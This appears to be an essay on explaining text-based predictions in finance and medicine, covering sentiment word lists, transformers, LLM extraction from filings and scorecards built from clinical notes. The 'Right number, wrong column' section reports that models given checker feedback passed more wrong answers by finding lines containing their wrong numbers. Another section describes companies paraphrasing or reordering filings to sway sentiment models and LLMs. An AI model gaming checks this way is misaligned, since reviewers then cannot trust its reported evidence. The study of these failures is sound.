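There is little evidence on what analysts need from an LLM's explanations. The accounting firm PwC reports in *When AI becomes the reader* (2026) that 62 per cent of investors use AI to analyse filings and call transcripts, but this figure doesn't show how they check the results. For *The Structure of Financial Equity Research Reports* (2024), researchers interviewed ten analysts for 45 minutes each about the questions analysts' reports should answer. Some of the analysts considered managers' qualifications and their own impressions of managers' competence. An LLM could cite a page to support what it says about a manager's qualifications, but not for an analyst's impressions.

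The closest study of explanations is *Identifying XAI User Needs* (Kim, Maathuis and colleagues, 2024), which reports interviews with ten people at two companies. One company lends to businesses and uses a model that shows the three main factors behind each score. The other supplies software that scores insurance claims for fraud and shows five factors. People at both companies combined the model's output with their own information, such as qualitative knowledge of the borrower. They also wanted explanations that pointed to a next step, but only one of 73 published user studies had evaluated whether explanations did this.

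The need for a coherent story that connects the factors came up only in the fraud interviews. A fraud investigator needs a plausible account of what happened, whereas checking a loan request is more like going through a list. An analyst probably needs such an account too, because falling sales, unsold stock and new debt mean more together than separately. But the study did not cover analysts or software that reads filings, and its fraud interviewees were developers and consultants describing what claim handlers wanted.

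### One sentence and two columns

Suppose an earnings release contains the sentence "Net loss narrowed to $12 million from $20 million." The company is still losing money, but 40 per cent less than before.

A word list counts "loss" as negative. If it contains neither "narrowed" nor "widened", it gives "Net loss widened to $20 million from $12 million" the same score as a sentence reporting that the loss narrowed. The analyst can at least see that the word "loss" caused the bad score, and that this is a poor reason for it.

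A transformer might do better. Suppose a classifier gives the sentence a 0.80 probability of being good news. The probability is 0.20 without "narrowed", and 0.50 without "loss" or without both words. SHAP then gives "narrowed" a value of +0.30 and "loss" a value of zero. The analyst learns that the verb mattered, but not how much the loss shrank. The classifier might give the same output if the two amounts were swapped.

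A stated calculation, (20 − 12) / 20 = 40 per cent, is more useful because she can check the arithmetic and both inputs. But the sentence doesn't specify whether the $20 million was the previous quarter's loss or the loss a year earlier. Two columns of the income statement would settle that:

| $ millions | Third quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Net income (loss) | (12) | (20) |

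The headings give the periods and the unit, and the brackets mark losses, but the analyst can't tell from the columns why the result improved. If the company made a one-off gain of $10 million in 2026 by selling a building, its loss without the sale would have been $22 million, 10 per cent larger than a year earlier. She might find the sale only in a note to the accounts, so she needs the text to judge what the change means.

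### Why finance has its own word lists

Researchers used to measure the tone of company reports with general dictionaries. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) tested a Harvard list developed for psychology and sociology on 50,115 annual reports. They found that 73.8 per cent of the words it counted as negative are not usually negative in finance. These included "tax", "costs", "capital" and "vice" (mostly from "vice-president"). Other words merely reflected the company's industry. In the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines, "mine" made up over a quarter of the negative count.

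Another general dictionary, Diction, had similar problems. *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis* (Loughran and McDonald, 2015) estimates that it mislabels about 83 per cent of the optimistic words and 70 per cent of the pessimistic words it finds in annual reports.

To build a replacement, Loughran and McDonald examined every word that appeared in at least 5 per cent of the reports and chose 2,337 negative ones, including related forms. The score is easy to explain, because an analyst can see every word it counts. But "loss" and "losses" account for 15 per cent of the negative words counted, so the example sentence is not a rare exception. The method adjusts for negation only before positive words, as in "did not benefit", so it would not help with "narrowed". It leaves out negation before negative words because companies seldom write phrases like "not terrible earnings".

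Loughran and McDonald's new list tracked share returns around the filing date better than the Harvard list, though both correlations were tiny (−0.021 and −0.004). When they gave less weight to words that appear in most reports, the two lists produced similar results, so much of the Harvard list's weakness came from a few very common words.

### From word lists to language models

Researchers have since tried to combine readable word lists with the accuracy of transformers. *Sentiment Analysis in Finance* (2023) used SHAP scores from transformers to build a word list automatically, and this list classified financial texts better than Loughran and McDonald's. An analyst can read the list, but it still treats "loss" the same way before "narrowed" as before "widened", even though the transformer used to build it may have distinguished the two uses.

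*Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (Bisharat and Hean, 2026) compared twelve methods on 2,264 sentences from financial news that human annotators had unanimously labelled positive, neutral or negative. The table shows three of the methods. FinBERT-Tone is a BERT model adapted to finance, and Qwen 2.5 is a small general LLM.

| Method | Correct (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Always answering "neutral" | about 61 |
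| Loughran and McDonald's word list | 64.3 |
| FinBERT-Tone | 91.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, with 3 billion parameters | 92.1 |

The word list barely beat a method that ignores the text. Some other finance models scored above 97 per cent, but several had been trained on the same sentences. In *Fine-tuning of lightweight large language models for sentiment classification* (2025), small general LLMs also outperformed FinBERT with little or no training on the task.

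Accuracy on these sentences did not make tone scores more useful for predicting share prices. When Bisharat and Hean tested 221 earnings releases from 15 large companies, several methods' scores were associated with whether earnings beat or missed forecasts, but none was significantly associated with the next day's return. The test may have missed some reactions because they measured returns from the close on the announcement day, which is too late for a company that reports before the market opens.

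For a long document, the software can report tone as the share of sentences the model classifies as negative, with a link to each. The analyst can then read those sentences and reject any that are misclassified, but she would still have to search the rest of the document for negative sentences the model missed.

### Right number, wrong column

Earlier tests of LLMs on company filings mainly graded the final answer. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) also required models to name the page where each number appeared and quote the text containing it. A program then checked that the quotation was on that page and included the number. Ten models, each small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, answered 1,000 questions about 90 filings.

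In the basic test, the models gave the right figure with valid evidence for between 17.1 and 82.7 per cent of the questions answerable from the pages. They also gave 944 wrong answers that passed every check. Of these, 57 per cent had the wrong scale or unit, such as thousands instead of millions, and 30 per cent came from another period or column of the correct line. As with legal citations, a wrong answer can come with a genuine source. In one case, a model quoted a Bank of America line with four numbers and picked the wrong one.

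Telling the models which check they had failed and letting them try again raised accuracy by up to 3.9 points, but for four models it also significantly increased the number of wrong answers that passed. A model can satisfy the checker by finding a line that contains its wrong number. Nandula suggests also requiring models to quote the column heading and the statement of units, which would catch many of these errors.

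The models found 79.2 per cent of current figures in the main financial statements, 46.0 per cent of those for segments (the separate parts of a company's business) and 41.4 per cent of those in prose. Because the score for segments was so low, these results do not show a clear advantage for tables. One model, gpt-oss-20b, did better on prose (73 per cent) than on segments (53 per cent). The models also received each page as plain text, in which a number may be far from its column heading.

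Larger models make similar mistakes less often. Zhu, White and colleagues (*NumTrace*, 2026) gave three models 540 questions about financial statements, executives' deferred pay and Form 13F, on which investment managers list their shareholdings. They graded separately whether each number matched its source and whether the model described it correctly, including its company, period and unit.

| Share of graded figures (per cent) | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
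|---|---|---|---|
| Number matches the source | 99.0 | 98.8 | 95.2 |
| Number has the claimed meaning | 93.8 | 94.7 | 84.6 |
| Right number, wrong meaning | 6.2 | 5.3 | 14.9 |

GPT-6 Astra gave the investment group Point72's holding in the games company Take-Two as 256 shares. One firm in the group held that many, but the whole group held 2,854,645. On questions about such groups, fewer than half of each model's figures matched their descriptions, though the questions covered only nine groups.

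Zhu and colleagues checked every input to each calculated figure as well as the arithmetic. In 39 of Claude's 90 errors of meaning, the arithmetic was correct but the inputs or formula were wrong. A stated formula helps the analyst only if she can also see what each input represents.

The Point72 error came from a table, so a number's column doesn't always make its meaning clear. Form 13F's instructions determine which firms count towards a group's total. They also changed the unit for the value of holdings from thousands of dollars to dollars in January 2023. An analyst who didn't know this and compared columns from before and after the change could be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

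The grading was difficult to get right. Under an early version of the scoring program, only 70.8 per cent of Claude's figures had the claimed meaning. Fixing the program raised this to 93.8 per cent on the same answers. A financial analyst who reviewed a sample broadly confirmed the final results, with 88.0 per cent for the three models together, against 90.6 per cent from the program.

Another test, *Fin-RATE* (2026), checks for omissions by comparing each answer with a list of key points. An answer with no errors counts as only partly correct if it leaves out something essential, such as the sale of the building.

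### Companies write for the software

People other than analysts also know that software reads company reports. Automated downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

Loughran and McDonald published a long list of influential words because they foresaw that managers would avoid a short list of words known to lower the share price. A long list is harder to avoid.

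Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, tested whether companies avoided words on a new list of negative terms. They counted an internet address as an automated reader if it downloaded more than 50 companies' filings in a day. Until the list appeared in print in 2011, companies with many and few automated readers followed similar trends in their use of its words relative to the Harvard list's negative words. Afterward, companies with many automated readers cut back more on the new list's words. Automated readership one standard deviation higher was associated with about one fewer of these words per 1,000. The companies with many automated readers did not cut back on the Harvard list's words, which suggests that some managers replaced the new list's words with words from the Harvard list.

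The list had been available online since 2009, which makes the timing less clear-cut. Companies also had less bad news to report after the financial crisis, but the results held when Cao and colleagues controlled for events such as restructurings and corrected accounts. Companies avoided the words more if they needed to raise money and less if they faced a higher risk of lawsuits, as one would expect if they did so deliberately.

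The problem persists when a language model replaces the list. After Google released BERT in 2018, companies whose investors had more AI expertise reduced the share of sentences that BERT rated negative. A company can do this without understanding the model, by running several drafts through it and keeping the one with the best score.

LLMs make such rewording easy. *Sentiment Spin* (2023) used GPT-3 to reword negative sentences and fooled word-list methods almost 99 per cent of the time. In *Battle of Transformers* (Leippold and Turetken, 2024), GPT-4o's paraphrases cut FinBERT's accuracy from 97.2 to 71.0 per cent, according to a summary in tommijohnsen's *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*. In the summary's example, a model could rate "Operating profit rose 10 percent to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million" as positive but "Operating profit increased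 to EUR 566 million, up from EUR 515 million" as neutral. Both sentences give the same two profit figures, so the growth calculated from them is the same.

Companies can also influence an LLM by reordering a filing's paragraphs. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) describes a class at the University of Chicago in which students do this to get more favourable responses from LLMs. Some models give less weight to the middle of a document. A word list would give the same score in any order, so this cruder method is harder to manipulate by reordering.

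Not all adaptation is deceptive. In *10 AI-Friendly Drafting Pointers for Earnings Release Drafters*, the lawyer Romanek advises companies to label their figures consistently in XBRL, a format that records what each number measures, its period and its unit. Consistent labels would make the figures easier to trace. *More Than Human* found that AI-written language in earnings calls was more positive but did not appear to help managers mislead investors, and that managers with stronger reasons to mislead used less of it.

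Some companies may respond to AI reading their reports by disclosing less, which leaves analysts fewer figures to trace. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* reports that companies whose disclosures were more heavily processed by AI reduced their voluntary disclosures after ChatGPT launched.

### Scorecards can be gamed too

Cao and colleagues point out that people have a reason to manipulate the inputs of any model whose rules they can observe or work out. This applies to scorecards as well as word lists. Suppose a lender gives companies points for low debt at the end of each quarter. A company could repay a loan on 30 September and borrow the money again on 1 October. Its debt figure for 30 September would be true and traceable to the right page, period and unit, but would understate what the company usually owes.

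But the company has to find the cash for a day, and the lender can make the trick more expensive by using average debt over the quarter.

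## Turning documents into tables before deciding

A bank that uses letters, or a hospital that uses notes, could avoid much of the trouble with explaining text by using an LLM only to turn each document into a table of named facts. The LLM answers questions such as whether the applicant has ever defaulted. A scorecard is then used to decide, and it calculates the prediction from the table with arithmetic that anyone can read.

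### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that for decisions such as bail and medical treatment, people should build an interpretable model instead of explaining an opaque one afterwards. An explanation that always matched the opaque model could replace it, so a separate explanation must differ from the model in some cases. If it matches for 90 per cent of defendants, a judge can't tell whether the defendant before her is among the other 10 per cent.

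An explanation can also match a model's outputs for the wrong reason. Age and criminal record correlate with race in US data, so an explanation based on race could predict a model's outputs fairly well even if the model never used race. When people can read a model, they can also adjust for what it leaves out. COMPAS does not count the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

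Rudin argues that choosing a readable model for these advantages doesn't usually mean giving up much accuracy. Many different models tend to fit a limited amount of data about equally well, and a large, varied set of good models probably includes a simple one. In one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a 2018 competition on credit data, readable models did as well as opaque ones.

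Both examples come from tables, and Rudin limits the claim to structured data with meaningful features. She accepts that the choice of method matters more for raw pixels and sound. One of her projects did use text, combining repair tickets written in ordinary language with other records to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The most accurate models were simple ones, built on features that her team had refined over several rounds. An LLM could now do some of the work of building and refining those features.

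Her objection to explanations goes too far in one respect, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false, as with LIME's finding about "Posting". But the objection is hard to answer for a defendant, who needs the reasons for the decision in his own case.

### A scorecard for a hospital note

Suppose a hospital wants to predict on admission which patients will stay longer than a week.

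1. Doctors write questions that a note can answer, such as whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
2. An LLM answers every question for several thousand past patients and quotes the passage behind each answer.
3. Logistic regression finds the weights that best predict which of these patients stayed long, and the hospital converts the weights into points. (Rudin warns that simply rounding them tends to make a scorecard less accurate, and uses software that searches for good whole-number points directly.)
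4. For a new patient, the LLM answers the same questions and ordinary code adds up the points.

An invented patient might get the following result, on a scorecard that predicts a long stay at 5 points or more.

| Question | Answer | Passage | Points for "yes" | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease? | Yes | "CKD stage 3" | +2 | 2 |
| Diabetes? | Yes | "type 2 diabetes" | +1 | 1 |
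| In hospital in the past six months? | Yes | "discharged six weeks ago" | +2 | 2 |
| Fever on arrival? | No | "afebrile" | +1 | 0 |
| Walks without help? | Yes | "walks unaided" | −1 | −1 |
| Lives alone? | Unknown | none | +2 | 0 or 2 |

The table records kidney disease as one fact instead of scoring three words separately, and the doctor can check most answers against a few words of the note. The total is 4 or 6, depending on whether the patient lives alone. That isn't in the note, so the hospital can't classify her until someone asks. Software that treated the missing answer as "no" would predict a short stay.

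Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tested the mistake of treating missing findings as normal, using 1,200 invented emergency cases and six established medical formulas, including the HEART score for chest pain. An LLM marked each finding as present, absent or unknown. Code then worked out which scores were still possible and asked a simulated doctor only questions that could change the risk category. This method put 99.4 per cent of patients in the right category. When the code treated missing findings as normal, accuracy fell to 91.2 per cent, and 8.5 per cent of patients were placed in too low a category. Real documents often have such gaps. Only 52 per cent of 584 published case reports contained enough information to determine the risk category, and for HEART only 13 per cent did.

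An unrestricted agent, Claude Opus 5.5, was equally accurate (99.6 per cent), though about a tenth of its questions could not have changed the result. The test counted an answer as correct if it matched what the formula gives for the true facts, so it measured how well software fills in a scorecard, not how well the scorecard predicts what happens to patients.

### The cost of a short list

McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLL*, measured the loss of accuracy on real hospital text. To predict readmission and in-hospital death, they had an LLM answer twelve questions about each patient. Ten were about common diagnoses, and the other two covered chronic illness and whether the condition was life-threatening. For a third task, sorting chest X-ray reports by finding, a radiologist wrote 105 questions, such as "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?" In the table, a score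 of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Readmission | Death | X-ray reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, yes-or-no answers | 0.603 | 0.719 | 0.828 |
| Linear, answers as probabilities | 0.626 | 0.806 | 0.889 |
| BERT trained on clinical text | 0.661 | 0.874 | 0.991 |
| Linear, weights for 30,000 words | 0.694 | 0.872 | 0.952 |

The word-count model is as linear as the scorecard, yet it did about as well as BERT on the first two tasks. The scorecard's weaker results on those tasks must therefore come from reducing each note to twelve imperfectly extracted facts, not from adding up weights. But the word-count model has 30,000 weights, too many for anyone to read, and with only 100 words it did slightly worse than the questions. BERT's lead on X-ray reports is partly artificial, because the reports often state the finding outright.

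Probabilities preserve the LLM's uncertainty, and *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping them improves later statistical analysis. But a doctor would find "0.62 chronic illness" harder to dispute than "yes".

Adding the two general questions raised the score for predicting death from 0.752 to 0.806. But asking whether a condition is life-threatening comes close to asking whether the patient will die. McInerney and colleagues warn that if a question paraphrases the prediction, the LLM's answer needs explaining as much as the prediction did.

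One of the readable weights showed that the model counted a dark area at the top of a lung as evidence against atelectasis, in which part of the lung is airless. Yet such an area can indicate a pneumothorax, in which air outside the lung makes it collapse, and a pneumothorax can cause atelectasis. The researchers suspect that radiologists who find an urgent problem such as a pneumothorax often don't go on to report the atelectasis. If so, the model had learned a reporting habit, which the radiologist could spot from a single weight.

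### Weights for phrases and layers of concepts

In *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022) gave every short phrase a weight instead of asking questions. Their model, Aug-GAM, uses BERT to turn each phrase, such as "not good", into a vector. Training finds one formula that converts these vectors into weights, so even a phrase that never appeared in training can get a sensible weight. After training, the model runs without BERT and adds up the weights of the phrases in a text.

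On four collections of short texts, Aug-GAM was 4 to 6 percentage points less accurate than BERT. It classified 92.8 per cent of sentences from financial news correctly, compared with 85.0 per cent for ordinary phrase counts and 98.0 per cent for BERT. When Aug-GAM handled the half of the texts it was most confident about and BERT handled the rest, accuracy was about half a point below BERT's. A bank that divided applications this way would have readable reasons for the clear cases but not for borderline applicants, who have the most cause to dispute the result. Aug-GAM also gives a phrase the same weight whatever the rest of the document contains, so it can account for "not missed" but not for a correction two sentences later.

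Concept bottleneck models are neural networks with a readable layer that holds a number for each named concept. The output depends only on those numbers. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) describes versions for text in which GPT-4 infers the concepts, so people don't have to label them by hand.

*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) lets the network form its own concepts, which an LLM then names from the phrases that activate them. The model performed close to an unrestricted transformer at detecting toxic comments but did worse at recognising emotions. Ranjbar and colleagues warn that a generated name can sound plausible even when the evidence for it is weak. They also test whether removing the concepts that support a prediction changes the output more than removing random ones, which can confirm that the model uses those concepts but not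 that their names are accurate.

Some concepts inside a model make little medical sense. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) lists several that pushed a model towards predicting death. One was palliative care, but a soft abdomen with normal bowel sounds, which is usually reassuring, had a slightly larger effect. Others reflected only the format of the notes, and the researchers removed their influence. A hospital that writes its own questions is less likely to include such cues.

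### Newer experiments

An LLM can also propose the questions. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write ten yes-or-no questions, answer them for a few hundred examples and replace the least useful questions over 15 rounds. The table shows the percentage of test cases each method classified correctly.

| Method | News topics | Emotions | Credit risk |
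|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 80.0 | 31.3 | 62.3 |
| Ten questions, first version | 82.7 | 34.7 | 65.3 |
| Ten questions, revised | 81.3 | 41.0 | 69.0 |
| LLM deciding directly | 89.7 | 38.7 | 50.7 |

On news, the revised questions scored more than 8 points lower than the LLM deciding directly. On credit risk they scored 18 points higher, because the LLM alone classified 81 per cent of applicants as risky when only half were. But the comparison favours the questions, because their weights came from labelled examples and the LLM deciding directly was given none. The credit data was also a table written out as text. Ordinary code could have answered the questions, which set thresholds on the table's columns, such as whether the applicant had fewer than 15 satisfactory accounts.

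Bateni and Abdolali (2026), in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, had a small LLM extract 36 facts from notes about children with suspected appendicitis. XGBoost then made the diagnosis from those facts and was right for 85.1 per cent of 202 children. Three large commercial LLMs that diagnosed directly, without training cases, scored between 69 and 75 per cent. XGBoost scored 89.5 per cent on the original table, so extraction lowered accuracy by about 4 points. XGBoost is not a readable model, and logistic regression, which is, scored only 78.5 per cent on the same table. At a second hospital, the two models were just 3 points apart.

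The researchers generated the notes from the tables, so the notes contained the listed facts and little else that could matter. The list also includes the length of the hospital stay, which nobody knows at the time of diagnosis. Children who have an operation probably stay longer, so XGBoost may have learned part of the answer from the length of stay. A reader can notice this flaw because the inputs have names.

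In *Agent-Based Feature Generation from Clinical Notes for Outcome Prediction*, Wang, Vallon and colleagues (2025) used real notes to predict whether prostate cancer would return. Predictions from basic patient data scored 0.691 on the same scale as the *CHiLL* results. Adding features that doctors had spent a year defining and extracting raised the score to 0.771, and adding features that LLM agents chose and extracted by themselves raised it to 0.761. Fourteen standard ways of converting the notes to numbers, most of them opaque, did not raise the score. But only 11 of the 147 patients had a recurrence, so chance could explain much of the difference between methods.

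### When an extracted fact is wrong

Suppose an LLM extracts six facts about each patient and gets each fact right 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, all six facts will be right for about 74 per cent of patients (0.95⁶). That share would be 70 per cent if no patient ever had more than one error, and 95 per cent if the errors always fell on the same patients.

Measured error rates vary with the task. In *Dementia-R1* (2026), a clinician checked 600 test scores that an LLM had extracted from clinical notes and found 11 errors. At that rate, six facts would all be right for 89 per cent of patients. In three of the errors, the note only named the test and the LLM had made up a score. In *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data* (2026), Maliha and Kabir recovered heart patients' data from LLM-written notes with an average accuracy of 94.6 per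 cent. They used 11 facts per patient, so if errors were independent, only about 54 per cent of records would be entirely right. Rudin uses the same arithmetic to criticise COMPAS, which has more than 130 factors. If 1 per cent of them were mistyped, over half of the forms would contain a mistake.

When a fact is rare, an LLM's "yes" answers are less reliable than its overall accuracy suggests. Suppose 10 patients in 100 have kidney disease, and the LLM is right 95 per cent of the time whether or not a patient has it. On average, it will answer "yes" correctly for 9.5 patients and wrongly for 4.5, so about a third of its "yes" answers are false.

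A wrong fact doesn't always change the result. If the LLM had missed the invented patient's diabetes, her total would have been 3 or 5, and living alone would still have decided the result. But errors in what the LLM extracts from past notes can distort the weights for everyone. In the readmission task, coronary artery disease became a leading predictor when the LLM extracted it, but not when it came from the hospital's own codes. According to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), errors distort the weights when they are more common among some patients than others, and different LLMs make different errors. A hospital that switches to a new LLM may therefore need to refit its scorecard.

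Butler and colleagues recommend testing the extraction separately from the final prediction. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026) describes a framework for cancer data that does this and repeats the analysis with facts that people extracted.

The scorecard doesn't show why the LLM answered "yes", but this matters little for a factual question, because the quoted passage can justify the answer, as in medical coding. An "unknown" is harder to check, because a doctor has to read the whole note to confirm that it never mentions how the patient lives. The missing explanation matters more for questions that call for judgement. If a bank asked an LLM whether a business plan was realistic, the scorecard would show how much the answer counted but not why the LLM gave it.

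A table leaves out any fact that none of its questions cover. While checking 50 reports, the radiologist who wrote the 105 questions noticed many more features that would probably have helped. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tries to fill such gaps for a severe lung condition by having an LLM extract further concepts from the notes. A hospital can look for gaps by training an unrestricted model on the same notes. If that model predicts much better, either the list of questions is missing something or the model has found a shortcut, such as the underscores in anonymised notes. Rudin proposes legally requiring organisations that introduce opaque models to make a similar comparison, by reporting how accurate a readable model is.

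### Facts that a profession can list in advance

This approach suits lending well because lenders already know most of the facts they want. Three mentions of the same defaults become one entry, and the lender can cite a fact in the notice that the applicant can dispute. Rewording the letter doesn't help her as long as the LLM extracts the same facts. The lender can also help keep her surgery out of the decision by not asking the LLM about it, though it might still affect the LLM's other answers.

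Doctors have developed hundreds of scoring systems, and an LLM could fill them in if someone can ask the patient for any missing information. This approach works less well when the diagnosis depends on an unusual detail. Similarly, financial analysts can list revenue and debt in advance, but a one-off gain from selling a building matters only in the year it happens.

Some legal questions also suit this approach, such as whether an applicant to the European Court of Human Rights missed the deadline, but others don't. The outcome of the case about printouts sent to a prisoner depended partly on whether staff could reasonably check them all. Someone drafting questions about freedom of expression in advance would probably not think to ask that. Even if they did, a scorecard would fix whether the answer counts, and how much, before the two sides could argue about either at the hearing.

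Rudin gives the example of a crime whose circumstances are much worse than the charge suggests. A readable model lets the judge see that it omits those circumstances, but she still has to decide how much they matter.
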